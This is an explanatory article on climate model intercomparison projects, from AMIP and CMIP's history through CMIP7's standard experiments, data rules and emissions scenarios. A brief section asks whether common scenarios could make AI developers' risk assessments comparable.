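# Model intercomparison and common scenarios in climate science, and their possible use in AI risk assessment

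## What a model intercomparison project is and how climate science came to use them

In a model intercomparison project, independent research groups run the same experiments on their own computer models and publish the results in a common format. Climate scientists have organised such projects since the 1980s. The largest is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which compares global climate models. Its results supply much of the evidence in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments.

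Suppose one group publishes a figure of 2 °C of further warming by the end of the century and another publishes 4 °C. The second group may have assumed that people will go on burning more coal, or both may have assumed the same emissions but used models that respond to them differently. Nobody can tell which from the two figures alone. In an intercomparison project, both groups put the same emissions into their models over the same years, so any gap has to come from the models or from chance. The groups also have to let other people analyse their results. Before these projects, generally only the group itself and a few close collaborators did so, according to Durack, Taylor and colleagues in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, a history by CMIP's own organisers.

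A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice; an Earth system model also simulates the carbon cycle. *Climate Models* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC, describes how the program divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and uses physics to calculate each cell's temperature, pressure, wind and humidity, one time step after another. Many processes happen on scales too small for the grid, so modellers represent them with simplified rules. These rules differ between models, as CMIP explains in its overview of the project, so models that share the same basic physics can still give different answers.

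A forcing is a change in the Earth's energy balance caused by something outside the climate system, such as added carbon dioxide or a volcanic eruption. Scientists measure it in watts per square metre. A feedback is a response to warming that strengthens or weakens the warming. For example, melting ice exposes darker ground or water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. The IPCC glossary gives the strength of feedbacks in watts per square metre per degree. An ensemble is a set of model runs that researchers analyse together, from either several models or one model started in different states. A scenario is a plausible, internally consistent description of a future, which modellers use as an input rather than a forecast.

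### Three sources of difference

Projections of future climate can differ because of the scenario, the structure of the model, or internal variability, which is the climate's own chance fluctuations. The usual reference for this division is *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009). Scenarios differ because nobody knows how much greenhouse gas people will emit. Models given the same forcing still disagree because modelling centres made different choices when they built and tuned them. Internal variability would remain even with one model and one scenario. The climate system is chaotic, so a tiny change in the starting state produces a different sequence of warm and cool years. These fluctuations can reverse a warming trend for a decade or so.

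To find out how much each source contributes, Hawkins and Sutton took 15 climate models under three emissions scenarios and treated the total variance of the projections as a sum:

T = M + I + S

M is the variance between the models' responses to the same forcing, I is the variance from internal fluctuations, and S is the variance between the scenarios after averaging over the models. In the first decade, internal fluctuations made up 40 to 60 per cent of the total uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, differences between the models were the largest source almost everywhere. By the ninth, the choice of scenario dominated over much of the globe, though differences between the models still contributed more near the poles. Emissions cuts act slowly, and in these runs the three scenarios gave nearly identical global temperatures until about 2025.

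Hawkins and Sutton had too few repeated runs of each model, so they drew a smooth curve through a single run and counted the curve as the model's response and the wiggles around it as internal variability. But a natural fluctuation that lasts several decades bends the curve too, so this method wrongly counts it as part of the response. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, avoided this problem by using seven models that modelling centres had each run between 16 and 100 times from different starting states. The average over a model's runs gives its response, and the spread between them gives its internal variability. For the whole globe the older method held up well, with a possible error below 20 per cent. For smaller targets, such as temperature in the British Isles or rainfall in the Sahel, the error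 could reach 50 per cent.

These results also explain the design of an intercomparison project. A common scenario removes S from the comparison, and repeated runs average out most of I, which leaves M, the part modellers can work to reduce. Structural disagreement reflects imperfections in models, so better models should in principle reduce it, although Lehner and colleagues note that progress has been slow. Internal variability cannot be predicted once the effect of the starting state has faded. Scenarios have no probabilities attached, and an average of several is no more likely to occur than any one of them.

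### From weather forecasts to AMIP

Meteorologists began to compare atmospheric models in the 1950s, soon after building the first ones. In the early 1970s an international committee, the Working Group on Numerical Experimentation, began organising tests in which several weather models forecast the same cases, so that researchers could check the forecasts against each other and against the observed weather. Climate modellers did less of this, which Gates (1992), in *AMIP*, attributed partly to the computer time required and partly to the lack of a clear experimental strategy. In 1975 a US panel compared the results of several climate models, but it used whatever runs were available. Gates calls a comparison of such uncoordinated runs "level 1", and one for which the groups make their runs specifically "level 2".

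Two projects in the 1980s showed what the stricter kind of comparison could reveal. One, which began in 1982, compared radiation codes, the parts of a climate model that calculate how sunlight and heat pass through the air. Even for a cloudless sky, the codes differed by 30 to 70 watts per square metre in the heat radiation they calculated. By comparison, the forcings in the scenarios that CMIP later used run from 2.6 to 8.5 watts per square metre. The other project, FANGIO, prescribed the same change in sea surface temperature for 19 versions of atmospheric models and examined the feedbacks that followed. Durack and colleagues report its conclusion that clouds were the main cause of the differences in climate sensitivity (the eventual global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide), a cause that could not have been identified from the published sensitivities alone.

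In 1989 the US Department of Energy founded a permanent programme for this work at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which had the necessary computers. A year later the World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates international climate research, endorsed the programme's first large experiment, the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP). Every group simulated the years 1979 to 1988 using the same observed monthly sea surface temperatures and sea ice, and the same fixed values for the sun's output and carbon dioxide (345 parts per million). The protocol also specified a standard list of outputs. Because the sea conditions came from observations, errors in the simulated atmosphere could not be due to a bad ocean model. But to keep the rules simple, Gates and the other planners let each group decide how to treat soil, snow and vegetation, so differences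 over land could still have several causes.

The Livermore laboratory offered computer time to groups that needed it, and many of the models had never run for longer than a year. By 1995, 31 groups, almost the entire field, had taken part, according to *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut, 2020). Twenty-six subprojects then examined particular processes or regions, because AMIP's founders wanted to explain the differences between models as well as list them.

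### CMIP and the needs of the IPCC

A model whose sea temperatures come from past observations cannot simulate a future climate, so modellers had to couple the atmosphere to a simulated ocean. This is the "coupled" in CMIP. The IPCC, founded in 1988, wanted such simulations but had very few. When it prepared its first report, published in 1990, computers were too slow to run emissions scenarios through full climate models, so the scientists used much simpler ones. A 1992 supplement compared the warming from a gradual doubling of carbon dioxide in only four coupled models.

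CMIP began in 1995. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)* (Meehl, Boer and colleagues, 2000) describes its first two phases. CMIP1 collected simulations of an undisturbed climate from 21 models, virtually every coupled model then in existence. About half of the models relied on artificial corrections at the sea surface, mostly to the flows of heat and water, to keep the simulated climate from drifting. In CMIP2, which began in 1997, 17 of the groups ran simulations in which carbon dioxide rose by 1 per cent a year. This experiment continued the IPCC's 1992 comparison. At the project's first workshop, in Melbourne in 1998, researchers found that coupled models differed even in the pattern of warming. In some the eastern tropical Pacific warmed faster than the western, in others the warming was more even, and in a few the west warmed faster.

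In its third report, in 2001, the IPCC called for runs with more scenarios and larger ensembles. It had commissioned 40 emissions scenarios for that report but approved them only in 2000, so most modelling groups had time to run just two. CMIP's planners therefore brought the scenario runs into CMIP itself. They included three scenarios among CMIP3's 12 experiments and timed the phase so that the results would be ready for the IPCC's fourth report, in 2007. They also let any student or researcher download the output, whereas only a few groups had been able to study the output of earlier phases.

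The growth since then has been enormous, as figures from Durack and colleagues show:

| Phase | Planning began | Experiments | Data (gigabytes) | Main IPCC report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP1 | 1995 | 1 | about 1 | Third |
| CMIP2 | 1997 | 2 | about 500 | Third |
| CMIP3 | 2003 | 12 | 39,000 | Fourth |
| CMIP5 | 2008 | 37 | 1.5 million | Fifth |
| CMIP6 | 2013 | 322 | over 16 million | Sixth |

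There was no official CMIP4, because the organisers skipped a number to match the IPCC's. CMIP belongs to the World Climate Research Programme, and the IPCC assesses research without commissioning CMIP's experiments, but the IPCC's calendar has put heavy pressure on the modellers. CMIP5 had to serve economists and researchers on climate impacts as well as climate modellers, and Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues recount that it took so much computing and staff time that it blocked other research at the modelling centres. The planners of CMIP6 tried to reduce the IPCC's influence by requiring only a small set of fixed experiments. They made the scenario runs voluntary because a scenario combines many assumptions, which makes it a poor tool for understanding any single process. The voluntary part then grew until CMIP6 had more experiments than all earlier phases together.

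Scientists disagree about whether the growth has been worthwhile. In a public comment on *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, a history of the project by its organisers, Stevens (2025) argued that scientists had learned most of what they could from CMIP by CMIP3, and that there is little evidence that it has led to better models since. He accepted, however, that somebody has to keep the scenarios up to date. Ben Santer, a reviewer of the same manuscript, stressed CMIP's role in attributing observed warming to human activity, where it let researchers test a finding on many models instead of one. Both views can be right, because an archive can be very useful to people who need many models and still give the builders of those models little guidance on what to repair.

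CMIP7, the current phase, is designed to serve the IPCC without tying every experiment to its deadlines. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues set out the design in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (October 2025). A small subset of experiments, the fast track, goes ahead first for the IPCC's seventh assessment, and the research communities behind the other experiments work at their own pace. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues wrote in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (May 2026) that more than 30 modelling centres would probably contribute, and that governments had not yet agreed on when the IPCC's reports should appear. The first results are now coming in. On 16 November, the European climate modelling project EERIE held a session, *All things CMIP7* (2026), on data that groups had already submitted or were about to submit.

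### The question for AI

Companies that develop AI publish findings about the risks of their AI systems, meaning the trained AIs under assessment, using different methods and assumptions. The danger may be misuse, in which people deliberately use the AI system to cause harm, or loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it, though definitions of loss of control differ. To estimate the risk, a developer needs a risk model, a method that turns a scenario and evidence about the AI system into a likelihood and an amount of harm. If one developer reports a lower risk than another, an outsider cannot tell whether the difference comes from the AI systems, the risk models or only the scenarios. Comparing such findings is a level 1 comparison at best, in Gates's terms. Common scenarios brought climate modellers to level 2, and they might do the same for AI developers.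 But climate models all simulate the same Earth, whereas each developer assesses a different AI system, so two developers could follow the same protocol, arrive at different risks and both be right.

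## The experiments every climate model runs and the shared data rules

In Gates's terms, a level 2 comparison needs experiments that every group runs in the same way. CMIP7 has eight of them, called the DECK (Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, the German word for climate). Dunne and colleagues describe them as mandatory for every model that joins, although CMIP uses the milder word "encouraged" in its guidance for modellers. Each group chooses which other experiments to run.

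| Experiment | What the modellers impose | Simulated years | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| amip | Observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, 1979–2021 | 43 | Atmosphere and land, without errors from a simulated ocean |
| piControl | Constant conditions of 1850 | 400 or more | Internal variability and drift |
| abrupt-4xCO2 | Carbon dioxide at four times its 1850 level from the first day | 300 or more | Feedbacks and climate sensitivity |
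| 1pctCO2 | Carbon dioxide rising by 1 per cent a year | 150 | Warming while the forcing is still growing |
| historical | All known forcings, 1850–2021 | 172 | Agreement with the observed record |
| piClim-control | Conditions of 1850, fixed sea surface | 30 | Baseline for the other two piClim runs |
| piClim-anthro | Human influences of 2021, fixed sea surface | 30 | Total forcing from human activity |
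| piClim-4xCO2 | Quadrupled carbon dioxide, fixed sea surface | 30 | Forcing from carbon dioxide alone |

A group that runs each experiment once simulates at least 1,155 years.

The amip run repeats the 1990 experiment with a longer record. In the historical run, the model also simulates the ocean. If an error such as too much tropical rain appears in the historical run but not in amip, the likely cause is the simulated ocean or its link with the atmosphere.

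In abrupt-4xCO2, the simulated planet warms quickly at first and then more slowly as the deep ocean warms. Researchers estimate climate sensitivity from this run. The requested length was 150 years in earlier phases, but CMIP7's planners recommend 300 because the longer run gives a more reliable estimate. In 1pctCO2, the increase compounds, so carbon dioxide doubles after about 70 years and quadruples after about 140. Ocean warming lags throughout, as in the real world, so the warming at the moment of doubling is smaller than the eventual warming.

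The piClim runs deal with a complication in the idea of "the same forcing". Two models can receive exactly the same amount of carbon dioxide and still trap different amounts of heat, because they calculate radiation differently and their clouds adjust differently. To measure the forcing that a model really experiences, modellers switch off the ocean and hold the sea surface at the model's own pre-industrial temperatures. The planet then can hardly warm, and most feedbacks have nothing to respond to. The forcing F is the difference between two runs in N, the net flow of energy into the planet at the top of the atmosphere:

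F = N(piClim-4xCO2) − N(piClim-control)

Researchers can use F to tell whether one model warms more than another because its forcing is stronger or because it responds more strongly to the same forcing. CMIP6 only "strongly encouraged" these runs.

### Why the experiments are artificial

The abrupt-4xCO2 experiment quadruples carbon dioxide instantly, which will never happen in reality, but it changes nothing else. Realistic runs change many things at once. Over the past century, for example, greenhouse gases have warmed the planet while aerosols, the fine particles from burning fuel, have cooled it. A model that responds strongly to both can produce much the same temperature curve as one that responds weakly to both, so the historical run alone can't distinguish the two models. Quadrupling carbon dioxide also produces a response much larger than the climate's chance fluctuations, so a single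 run is often enough.

Unlike scenarios, which designers revise as the world changes, artificial experiments also stay the same from one phase of CMIP to the next, so researchers can compare a new model with its predecessors. CMIP's International Project Office (IPO) surveyed 25 modelling centres about the plans for CMIP7, and one wanted piControl and abrupt-4xCO2 left alone because they exist to track progress over time (*Fast Track v1 survey analysis*, 2024).

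Several groups have trained AI emulators, programs that learn from data to imitate a physics-based model with much less computation. *AI and climate modeling update* (Schmidt, 2026) describes an intercomparison of emulators of the atmosphere. They did well on short-term forecasts, the task they were built for, but gave very diverse and mostly unreliable answers when the organisers raised the ocean temperature uniformly. A comparison on ordinary weather alone would have missed this failure. Schmidt attributes it to the emulators learning correlations instead of physics. Tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, so an emulator learns to rely on persistence, and when the sea suddenly becomes warmer it continues as before, whereas a physics-based model would warm up.

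A model's response to doubled carbon dioxide is not always half its response to quadrupled carbon dioxide, and Dunne and colleagues note that the difference is large in some cases. CMIP7 therefore offers optional runs with doubled and with halved carbon dioxide. No one can check an artificial run such as a sudden quadrupling against observations, so the set also includes the amip and historical runs, which can be checked.

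### Why a run in which nothing happens is necessary

The control run, piControl, holds every outside influence constant for centuries. Its first use is to detect drift. The deep ocean can take thousands of years to settle, and few groups can run a model for that long beforehand, so most models are still warming or cooling slightly when the experiments begin. If a model is cooling by 0.1 °C per century for this reason, an abrupt-4xCO2 run that starts from it will contain the same cooling, and an analyst who ignores it will underestimate the warming. Analysts correct for drift by subtracting the matching years of the control run. The organisers therefore ask groups to continue the control run for as long as their longest other experiment, and to publish at least 100 years of it from before the point where the other runs branch off.

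The control run also shows how much the simulated climate fluctuates on its own. If it often warms by 0.2 °C over 30 years with no change in greenhouse gases or other external factors, a rise of that size in the historical run is weak evidence that those factors caused the warming.

CMIP7's control run holds volcanic particles constant at their average for 1850–2021 and solar output at its average over two solar cycles. Modellers use averages because they cannot repeat the particular eruptions and solar cycle of the 1850s for 400 years. If they left volcanoes out, the first eruption in the historical run would cool an ocean simulated without any earlier eruptions, and part of that cooling would be an artefact of the set-up.

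### What the protocol fixes and what it leaves free

The organisers fix the inputs, the dates and the branching points. By October 2025 they had issued twelve sets of input data for the past, including greenhouse gases, ozone, land use and volcanic particles. The historical run stops in 2021 because estimates of more recent emissions of short-lived pollutants are less certain.

Most groups used to prescribe the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Earth system models can instead take emissions and calculate the concentration, and CMIP7's planners want more groups to run them this way because governments set targets for emissions. But this adds another difference between models. By 2014, the end of CMIP6's historical period, the calculated concentrations ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high. Every group therefore prescribes the concentration in the abrupt-4xCO2, 1pctCO2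 and piClim runs, even if it uses emissions in other experiments.

CMIP lets modellers decide how to tune their models. Tuning means adjusting uncertain numbers in a model's simplified rules, such as how fast cloud droplets turn into rain, until the simulated climate looks reasonable. CMIP could hardly prescribe these numbers, because a value that suits one model's equations may mean nothing in another's. These tuning choices are also part of the structural disagreement that the project exists to study.

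Groups also decide for themselves how to carry out the spin-up, the long preliminary run that brings a model close to balance. Dunne and colleagues set no requirement, since methods vary widely and nobody knows the exact state of the ocean in 1850. They advise that the surface temperature should drift by well under the historical warming rate of roughly 1 °C per century. In CMIP6 the largest drift in ocean heat corresponded to 0.06 °C per century. Groups should also describe how they carried out the spin-up. Scimex's *Australia’s climate future* reported that the Australian model ACCESS-ESM1.6 was in the last stage of its spin-up before joining CMIP7.

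Modelling groups can also choose how many runs to do, because their computing budgets differ so much. One run of each experiment is enough to take part, though the organisers strongly encourage several historical runs. They advise starting these from points about 20 years apart in the control run, so that the ocean is in a different state each time.

An error in shared input data can affect every model that uses them, and one such error came to light early in 2026. CMIP IPO's *CMIP7 Updates for modelling groups* (2026) records that a community member noticed a jump between the ozone data for the control run and those for the historical run. Any model that used both files would have had a sudden change in ozone in 1850 that never took place. The corrected data contained about 10 per cent more ozone over the historical period. CMIP's leaders advised groups to repeat their historical runs, preferably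 before starting on the scenarios, but some could not. An error that all groups share leaves the comparison between them intact, but once only some have corrected it, differences in their results may again come from the inputs. The IPO asked any centre that had run both versions to come forward, because comparing the two runs shows how much the error affects the results.

### Names, units and files

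Identical experiments are of little use unless people can compare the results. The organisers learned this around 2000, when they began collecting much more detailed output from CMIP2 groups. Durack and colleagues recount that contributors and users soon needed uniform file formats and standard names, units and dimensions for every variable.

The variable emilnox, which is the amount of nitrogen oxides that lightning produces, shows why modelling groups need to use the same units. In the IPO's survey, one centre complained that CMIP6 had asked for it in moles per second, although related quantities were in kilograms per square metre per second. A mole is a fixed number of molecules, and a figure in moles per second refers to a whole grid cell. If two models have exactly the same lightning, but one has cells 100 km wide and the other has cells 200 km wide, the second model's figures in moles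 per second are four times as large because its cells have four times the area. A figure in kilograms also depends on how the analyst counts the molecules. The mass is 3.3 times as large if they are counted as nitrogen dioxide as it is if only the nitrogen in them is counted. If each group chose its own unit, an analyst could overlook either difference and wrongly conclude that the models disagreed by a large amount about lightning. When every group uses the same documented unit, even an awkward one, the analyst can apply one conversion to all the models.

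To prevent such confusion, CMIP publishes a data request, a list that defines the variables it wants from each experiment. For CMIP7, 106 authors from 25 countries worked on the list, which grew out of a core of 132 generally useful variables. Modeling groups convert their raw output to a common file format, usually with a program that CMIP provides, and the files then go through automatic checks. A file cannot enter the archive if it fails a serious check or lacks a registered label for its grid.

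The archive, the Earth System Grid Federation, is a network of data centres that users can search as a single collection. No one institution has to hold everything, and data can survive the loss of the centre that held it. When the Livermore laboratory shut down its part of the archive in 2025, CMIP transferred the holdings and promised to keep all CMIP6 data available for the foreseeable future. Storage space is still limited, and DKRZ, the German climate computing centre, has been removing rarely used CMIP6 data from its disks to make room for CMIP7. Dingley and colleagues expect the new phase to produce more than five million gigabytes, which would take two and a half years to download over a fast connection.

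According to CMIP's guidance for data users, each run has a label with four numbers that identify the run, its starting method, the version of the model's physics and the set of forcings. A group that changes a published file in any way must give it a new version number, and a public list records known errors. Every model also needs a standard description before its data can go online. In earlier phases, users had to piece this information together from journal articles, websites and technical reports. Anyone may use the data, but users have to cite and acknowledge the groups that produced them, partly so that those groups can show their funders that the work matters.

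### Who bears the cost

For CMIP6 the organisers endorsed 22 specialised projects, each with its own experiments and data requests. Any single project was reasonable, but the combined work looked enormous to the modelling centres, which wanted to deliver all of it in time for the IPCC's sixth assessment.

In the IPO's survey, ten of the 25 centres said that CMIP6's data request had been too large, and five said that it was so complex, and changed so often, that they could not set priorities. Among the centres that planned to run only part of the proposed new programme, nine cited the number of experiments and nine cited a lack of computing power or storage. One centre pointed out that the organisers' estimates of the resources required left out staff time, which can be prohibitive for some experiments. Another was inclined to refuse an experiment on artificially cooling the planet because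 it considered the experiment a moral hazard.

Dunne and colleagues acknowledge that the modelling community makes most of the investment, while those who analyse the output get the credit in the scientific literature. Citation rules help a little. But the modelling centres, the groups that prepare the inputs and those that maintain the archive all depend on national grants with different priorities, and none has lasting international funding for its share of the work.

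CMIP7's organisers responded by separating the small compulsory core from everything else. They no longer endorse whole projects, but about 40 specialised projects may use CMIP's inputs and archive. The organisers selected experiments from these projects to form the optional Assessment Fast Track, which includes the emissions scenarios, runs of the past century and a half with only one kind of forcing, and a version of amip with the sea 4 °C warmer.

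Whether this reduces the workload depends on how many groups feel free to decline experiments. The minimum run lengths that Dunne and colleagues list for the Fast Track add up to roughly 6,000 simulated years, about five times the DECK, although some of these runs need only the atmosphere or the land and so take less computing. In the survey, which covered an earlier version of the plan, 17 answers gave 5,000 years or fewer as a realistic amount. For most of the proposed experiments, between 11 and 19 centres planned to take part, and only the scenarios attracted all 25. If the centres keep to such plans, the set of models will differ between experiments, and multi-model averages will not be strictly comparable from one experiment to another.

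Several centres also asked for a data request that stays fixed once they have started, but new versions came out in September and December 2025 and in June 2026, and CMIP (2026) announced another in July. The changes were small; the June release affected fewer than 1 per cent of the variables.

### Where CMIP7 stands

The runs have started later than planned. In November 2025 about 14 centres told the CMIP IPO that they planned to deliver their control and historical runs and the highest- and lowest-emission scenarios by 1 July 2026. The input data for those two scenarios were due in January but were not complete until April, when the organisers also had to replace files in which all emissions from burning vegetation were zero. The archive's opening slipped from early in the year to May and then to June. On 4 June the IPO announced that the archive was ready for CMIP7 data.

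Groups that study the effects of climate change on crops, water and health need these results before they can begin their own simulations. One such project, ISIMIP, wrote to the modelling centres in April asking for any finished control and historical runs so that it could start preparing.

Speakers at EERIE's November session showed sea surface temperatures and trends from the new data, including some from a British Met Office model. CLIVAR, an international ocean and climate research programme, has scheduled a three-day meeting for January 2027 in Boulder, Taipei and Tokyo. Participants will compare the historical runs available by then with observations, and hope to turn the results into papers before 15 March 2027, the date CLIVAR gives as the deadline for the IPCC's next assessment.

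## How common emissions scenarios are made and what they claim

The DECK experiment that quadruples carbon dioxide overnight is useful even if nobody believes this will happen. An emissions scenario, however, has to describe a future that could happen, so somebody must make assumptions about population, technology and politics for the rest of the century. In CMIP, a group called ScenarioMIP does this. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out its design for the current phase in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*.

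### From a storyline to a climate model

The highest of the seven new scenarios, called High, began as a rule that emissions should be as high as is plausible if governments roll back their climate policies. Climate models cannot use this rule directly because they need yearly amounts of carbon dioxide, methane, sulphur and many other substances up to 2100, as well as maps of farmland and forest.

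ScenarioMIP uses storylines to turn the rule into numbers. The shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs) are five storylines of population, growth, technology and cooperation. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) gives their nicknames as sustainability (SSP1), middle of the road (SSP2), regional rivalry (SSP3), inequality (SSP4) and fossil-fuelled development (SSP5). Each also has figures for population and economic output, which researchers updated in 2024. SSP2 now has 9.9 billion people in 2100, a billion more than in the 2013 version.

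An integrated assessment model then turns the storyline into emissions. It simulates energy, land and the economy together, and uses assumptions such as the price of solar panels or a tax on carbon to calculate how much coal is burned and how much forest is cleared. Seven modelling teams took part, and more than one worked on each scenario, according to the dataset *ScenarioMIP-CMIP7 IAM quantification* (2026). For High, the teams tried two storylines. In SSP5, the economy grows fast and uses a lot of fossil fuel. In SSP3, nationalism revives, countries put up trade barriers and climate policy collapses. Emissions were similar, though often slightly higher under SSP5. The designers still preferred SSP3 because people would find it harder to adapt, which makes the scenario more interesting to researchers who study the damage from climate change.

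ScenarioMIP then selected one run per scenario as the marker, the version that climate models use. For High, it chose a run of GCAM by a team led from the University of Maryland. Some selection is unavoidable because running every team's version through climate models would take too much computing. But the other versions show how far integrated assessment models disagree about the same storyline, and this disagreement is hidden when every climate modeller uses the marker. Each of the seven markers also comes from a different integrated assessment model. Medium and Medium-to-Low share a storyline and are meant to follow the same emissions until 2040, but a Dutch model produced the first and a Brazilian model the second. Part of the difference between them may therefore come from the models rather than the policies.

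The marker's emissions also have to line up with the historical record. An integrated assessment model seldom reproduces recent emissions exactly. If its figure for 2023 were two billion tonnes too low, a climate model switching from the historical record to the scenario would receive a sudden drop in emissions that never happened, much like the jump in the ozone data. Analysts therefore harmonise the emissions by adjusting each pathway to match the observed record in a chosen year, which for CMIP7 is 2023. The teams had to keep close to current trends for 2024 and 2025, so the storylines take effect only from 2026. Analysts also run the harmonised emissions through simple climate models and an atmospheric chemistry model to produce concentrations for the groups that need them. Every climate modelling group then works from the same files.

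All seven scenarios leave out the effects of climate change on farming, energy use and economic growth. ScenarioMIP asked the teams to omit them because other researchers will use the scenarios to calculate those effects, and would count them twice if the inputs already contained them. Integrated assessment models also cover the effects only in part. Because of the omission, the economy in High develops as though 3 °C of warming did no harm, and Van Vuuren and colleagues concede that they judge the scenario plausible only on that assumption. In High-to-Low and Medium-to-Low, governments start to cut emissions partly because they have seen what warming does, but the figures for harvests and incomes don't include that damage.

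### Why storylines and forcing levels came apart

The IPCC developed earlier sets of scenarios in 1990 and 1992 and published a larger set in 2000, in the Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES). SRES had four main storylines. In A1, for instance, economies grow rapidly and population peaks in mid-century, while A2 describes a regionalised world with high population growth. Each storyline led to its own emissions and so to its own climate. *Climate change, malaria and neglected tropical diseases*, a review of health research, found that the studies it covers used so many different scenarios that their conclusions generally cannot be compared.

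In 2007 the IPCC wanted a new set of scenarios. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt recounts in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) that the scenario builders did not have time to develop new storylines before the climate modellers needed their inputs, so they split the job. First they picked four pathways that spanned the range in the published literature, called the representative concentration pathways (RCPs), and named each after its approximate forcing in 2100: 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 or 8.5 watts per square metre. Climate modellers ran these for CMIP5. The SSPs, the storylines that could lead to such forcings, were developed later, in time for CMIP6.

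Besides saving time, this approach lets researchers run the climate model once and combine the result with several societies, because very different societies can produce similar emissions and the model responds only to the emissions. *Health in the New Scenarios for Climate Change Research* describes this arrangement as a matrix, with forcing levels along one axis and SSPs along the other. Climate policy is the third component, since it determines whether a given society ends up at a higher or lower forcing. Someone who studies deaths from heat can take the climate of the 4.5 row and apply it first to the prosperous, cooperative world of SSP1 and then to the divided world of SSP3. The heat is the same in both, so any difference in deaths comes from people's circumstances. The name SSP5-8.5 refers to one cell of this matrix. Some cells are empty because the combination isn't plausible, such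 as SSP1 with a forcing of 8.5.

The matrix works only if equal global forcing produces about the same climate, wherever the emissions occur and whatever they consist of. This is a safe assumption for carbon dioxide, because the gas mixes throughout the atmosphere. Aerosols and changes in land use act more locally. Studies with single models have found that their location affects regional climate, but the pattern differs between models, so comparisons of many models show no clear regional signal. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that the limited evidence supports the assumption and ask for more research. Caution seems right, because a regional effect could be large even though models show different patterns.

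### The seven scenarios of CMIP7

The final emissions data became public on 1 September 2026. The warming figures below come from FaIR, a simple climate model that calculates the global temperature without simulating the atmosphere cell by cell. Hausfather ran 841 versions of it, chosen to match the IPCC's assessment of climate sensitivity and the warming observed so far. At that time modelling groups were only starting on the full simulations, whose results may differ. Emissions are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide, net of removals. Warming is relative to 1850–1900, and the ranges in brackets cover 90 per cent of the 841 results.

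| Scenario | Design rule | Storyline | Emissions in 2100, per year | Total emissions, 2024–2100 | Warming in 2100 (°C, simple model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, with climate policies rolled back | SSP3 | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | Like High until mid-century, then down to net zero by 2100 | SSP5 | −1 | 2,566 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies of 2025 stay frozen | SSP2 | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
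| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until 2040, then down to net zero by 2100 | SSP2 | −9 | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Likely to stay below 2 °C, no return to 1.5 °C this century | SSP2 | −9 | 673 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Very Low | 1.5 °C in 2100, exceeding it on the way by as little as plausible | SSP1 | −6 | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |
| Low-to-Negative | 1.5 °C in 2100 after exceeding it by more, then large removals | SSP2 | −25 | 384 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |

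Some of the scenarios reach nearly the same temperature in 2100 by very different routes. High-to-Low and Medium differ by only 0.1 °C that year, but in High-to-Low people have stopped adding carbon dioxide to the air, while in Medium they still emit 34 billion tonnes a year and the planet keeps warming. The three lowest scenarios lie within 0.2 °C of each other. For CMIP6, researchers had proposed a gap of 0.25 to 0.3 °C between scenarios, so that differences between them could be distinguished from chance fluctuations in climate model results. ScenarioMIP accepts smaller gaps this time to test whether the climate recovers after temperatures overshoot a target and come down again. It asks groups to run each scenario at least five times if they can, and suggests giving priority to the three lowest.

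The low scenarios all rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air, by growing forests or by using machines and chemistry. In Low-to-Negative, removals total 2,360 billion tonnes by 2150, equal to about 60 years of emissions at today's rate. About 1,750 billion tonnes of that would be stored underground. Hausfather compares this with a published estimate that people could prudently store 1,460 billion tonnes, though the estimate's range extends to 2,710 billion.

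The design rules leave the integrated assessment modellers many choices. Van Vuuren and colleagues published the design in April, before the final runs were public, and illustrated the scenarios with placeholder figures. In *The Retreat Continues*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. (2026) compared these with the final versions. The rules for High and Medium had not changed, but total carbon dioxide from fossil fuels up to 2100 fell by about a fifth in both, from 4,349 to 3,438 billion tonnes in High and from 3,098 to 2,528 billion tonnes in Medium.

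### From prescribed concentrations to prescribed emissions

The oceans, plants and soils absorb part of the carbon dioxide that people emit, and warming affects how much they absorb. Climate models disagree about this effect. The scenario runs in all earlier phases of CMIP did not show this disagreement, because every group used the same prescribed concentrations. Suppose that forests weaken quickly in the heat in one model but keep growing in another. Both models still use the same carbon dioxide concentration in 2080, so the weakened forests cannot add to the warming.

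CMIP7 asks groups whose models simulate the carbon cycle to start from emissions instead. The model with the weak forests now has more carbon dioxide in its air and warms more. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect the range of results to widen. The wider range better reflects uncertainty that already existed, but it makes a difference between two models harder to explain, so ScenarioMIP also asks each of these groups to run Medium a second time with prescribed concentrations. The difference between the two runs shows how much of a model's warming comes from its own carbon cycle. Groups can do the same for High and Low if they have the resources.

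Some models have no carbon cycle and must still use carbon dioxide concentrations instead of emissions. The groups running them all use the same middle estimate from simple climate models, so their results will probably vary less than those of groups that start from emissions. If an analyst pools the two kinds of run, the spread will depend partly on how many groups of each kind took part. All groups still use prescribed concentrations for methane and nitrous oxide.

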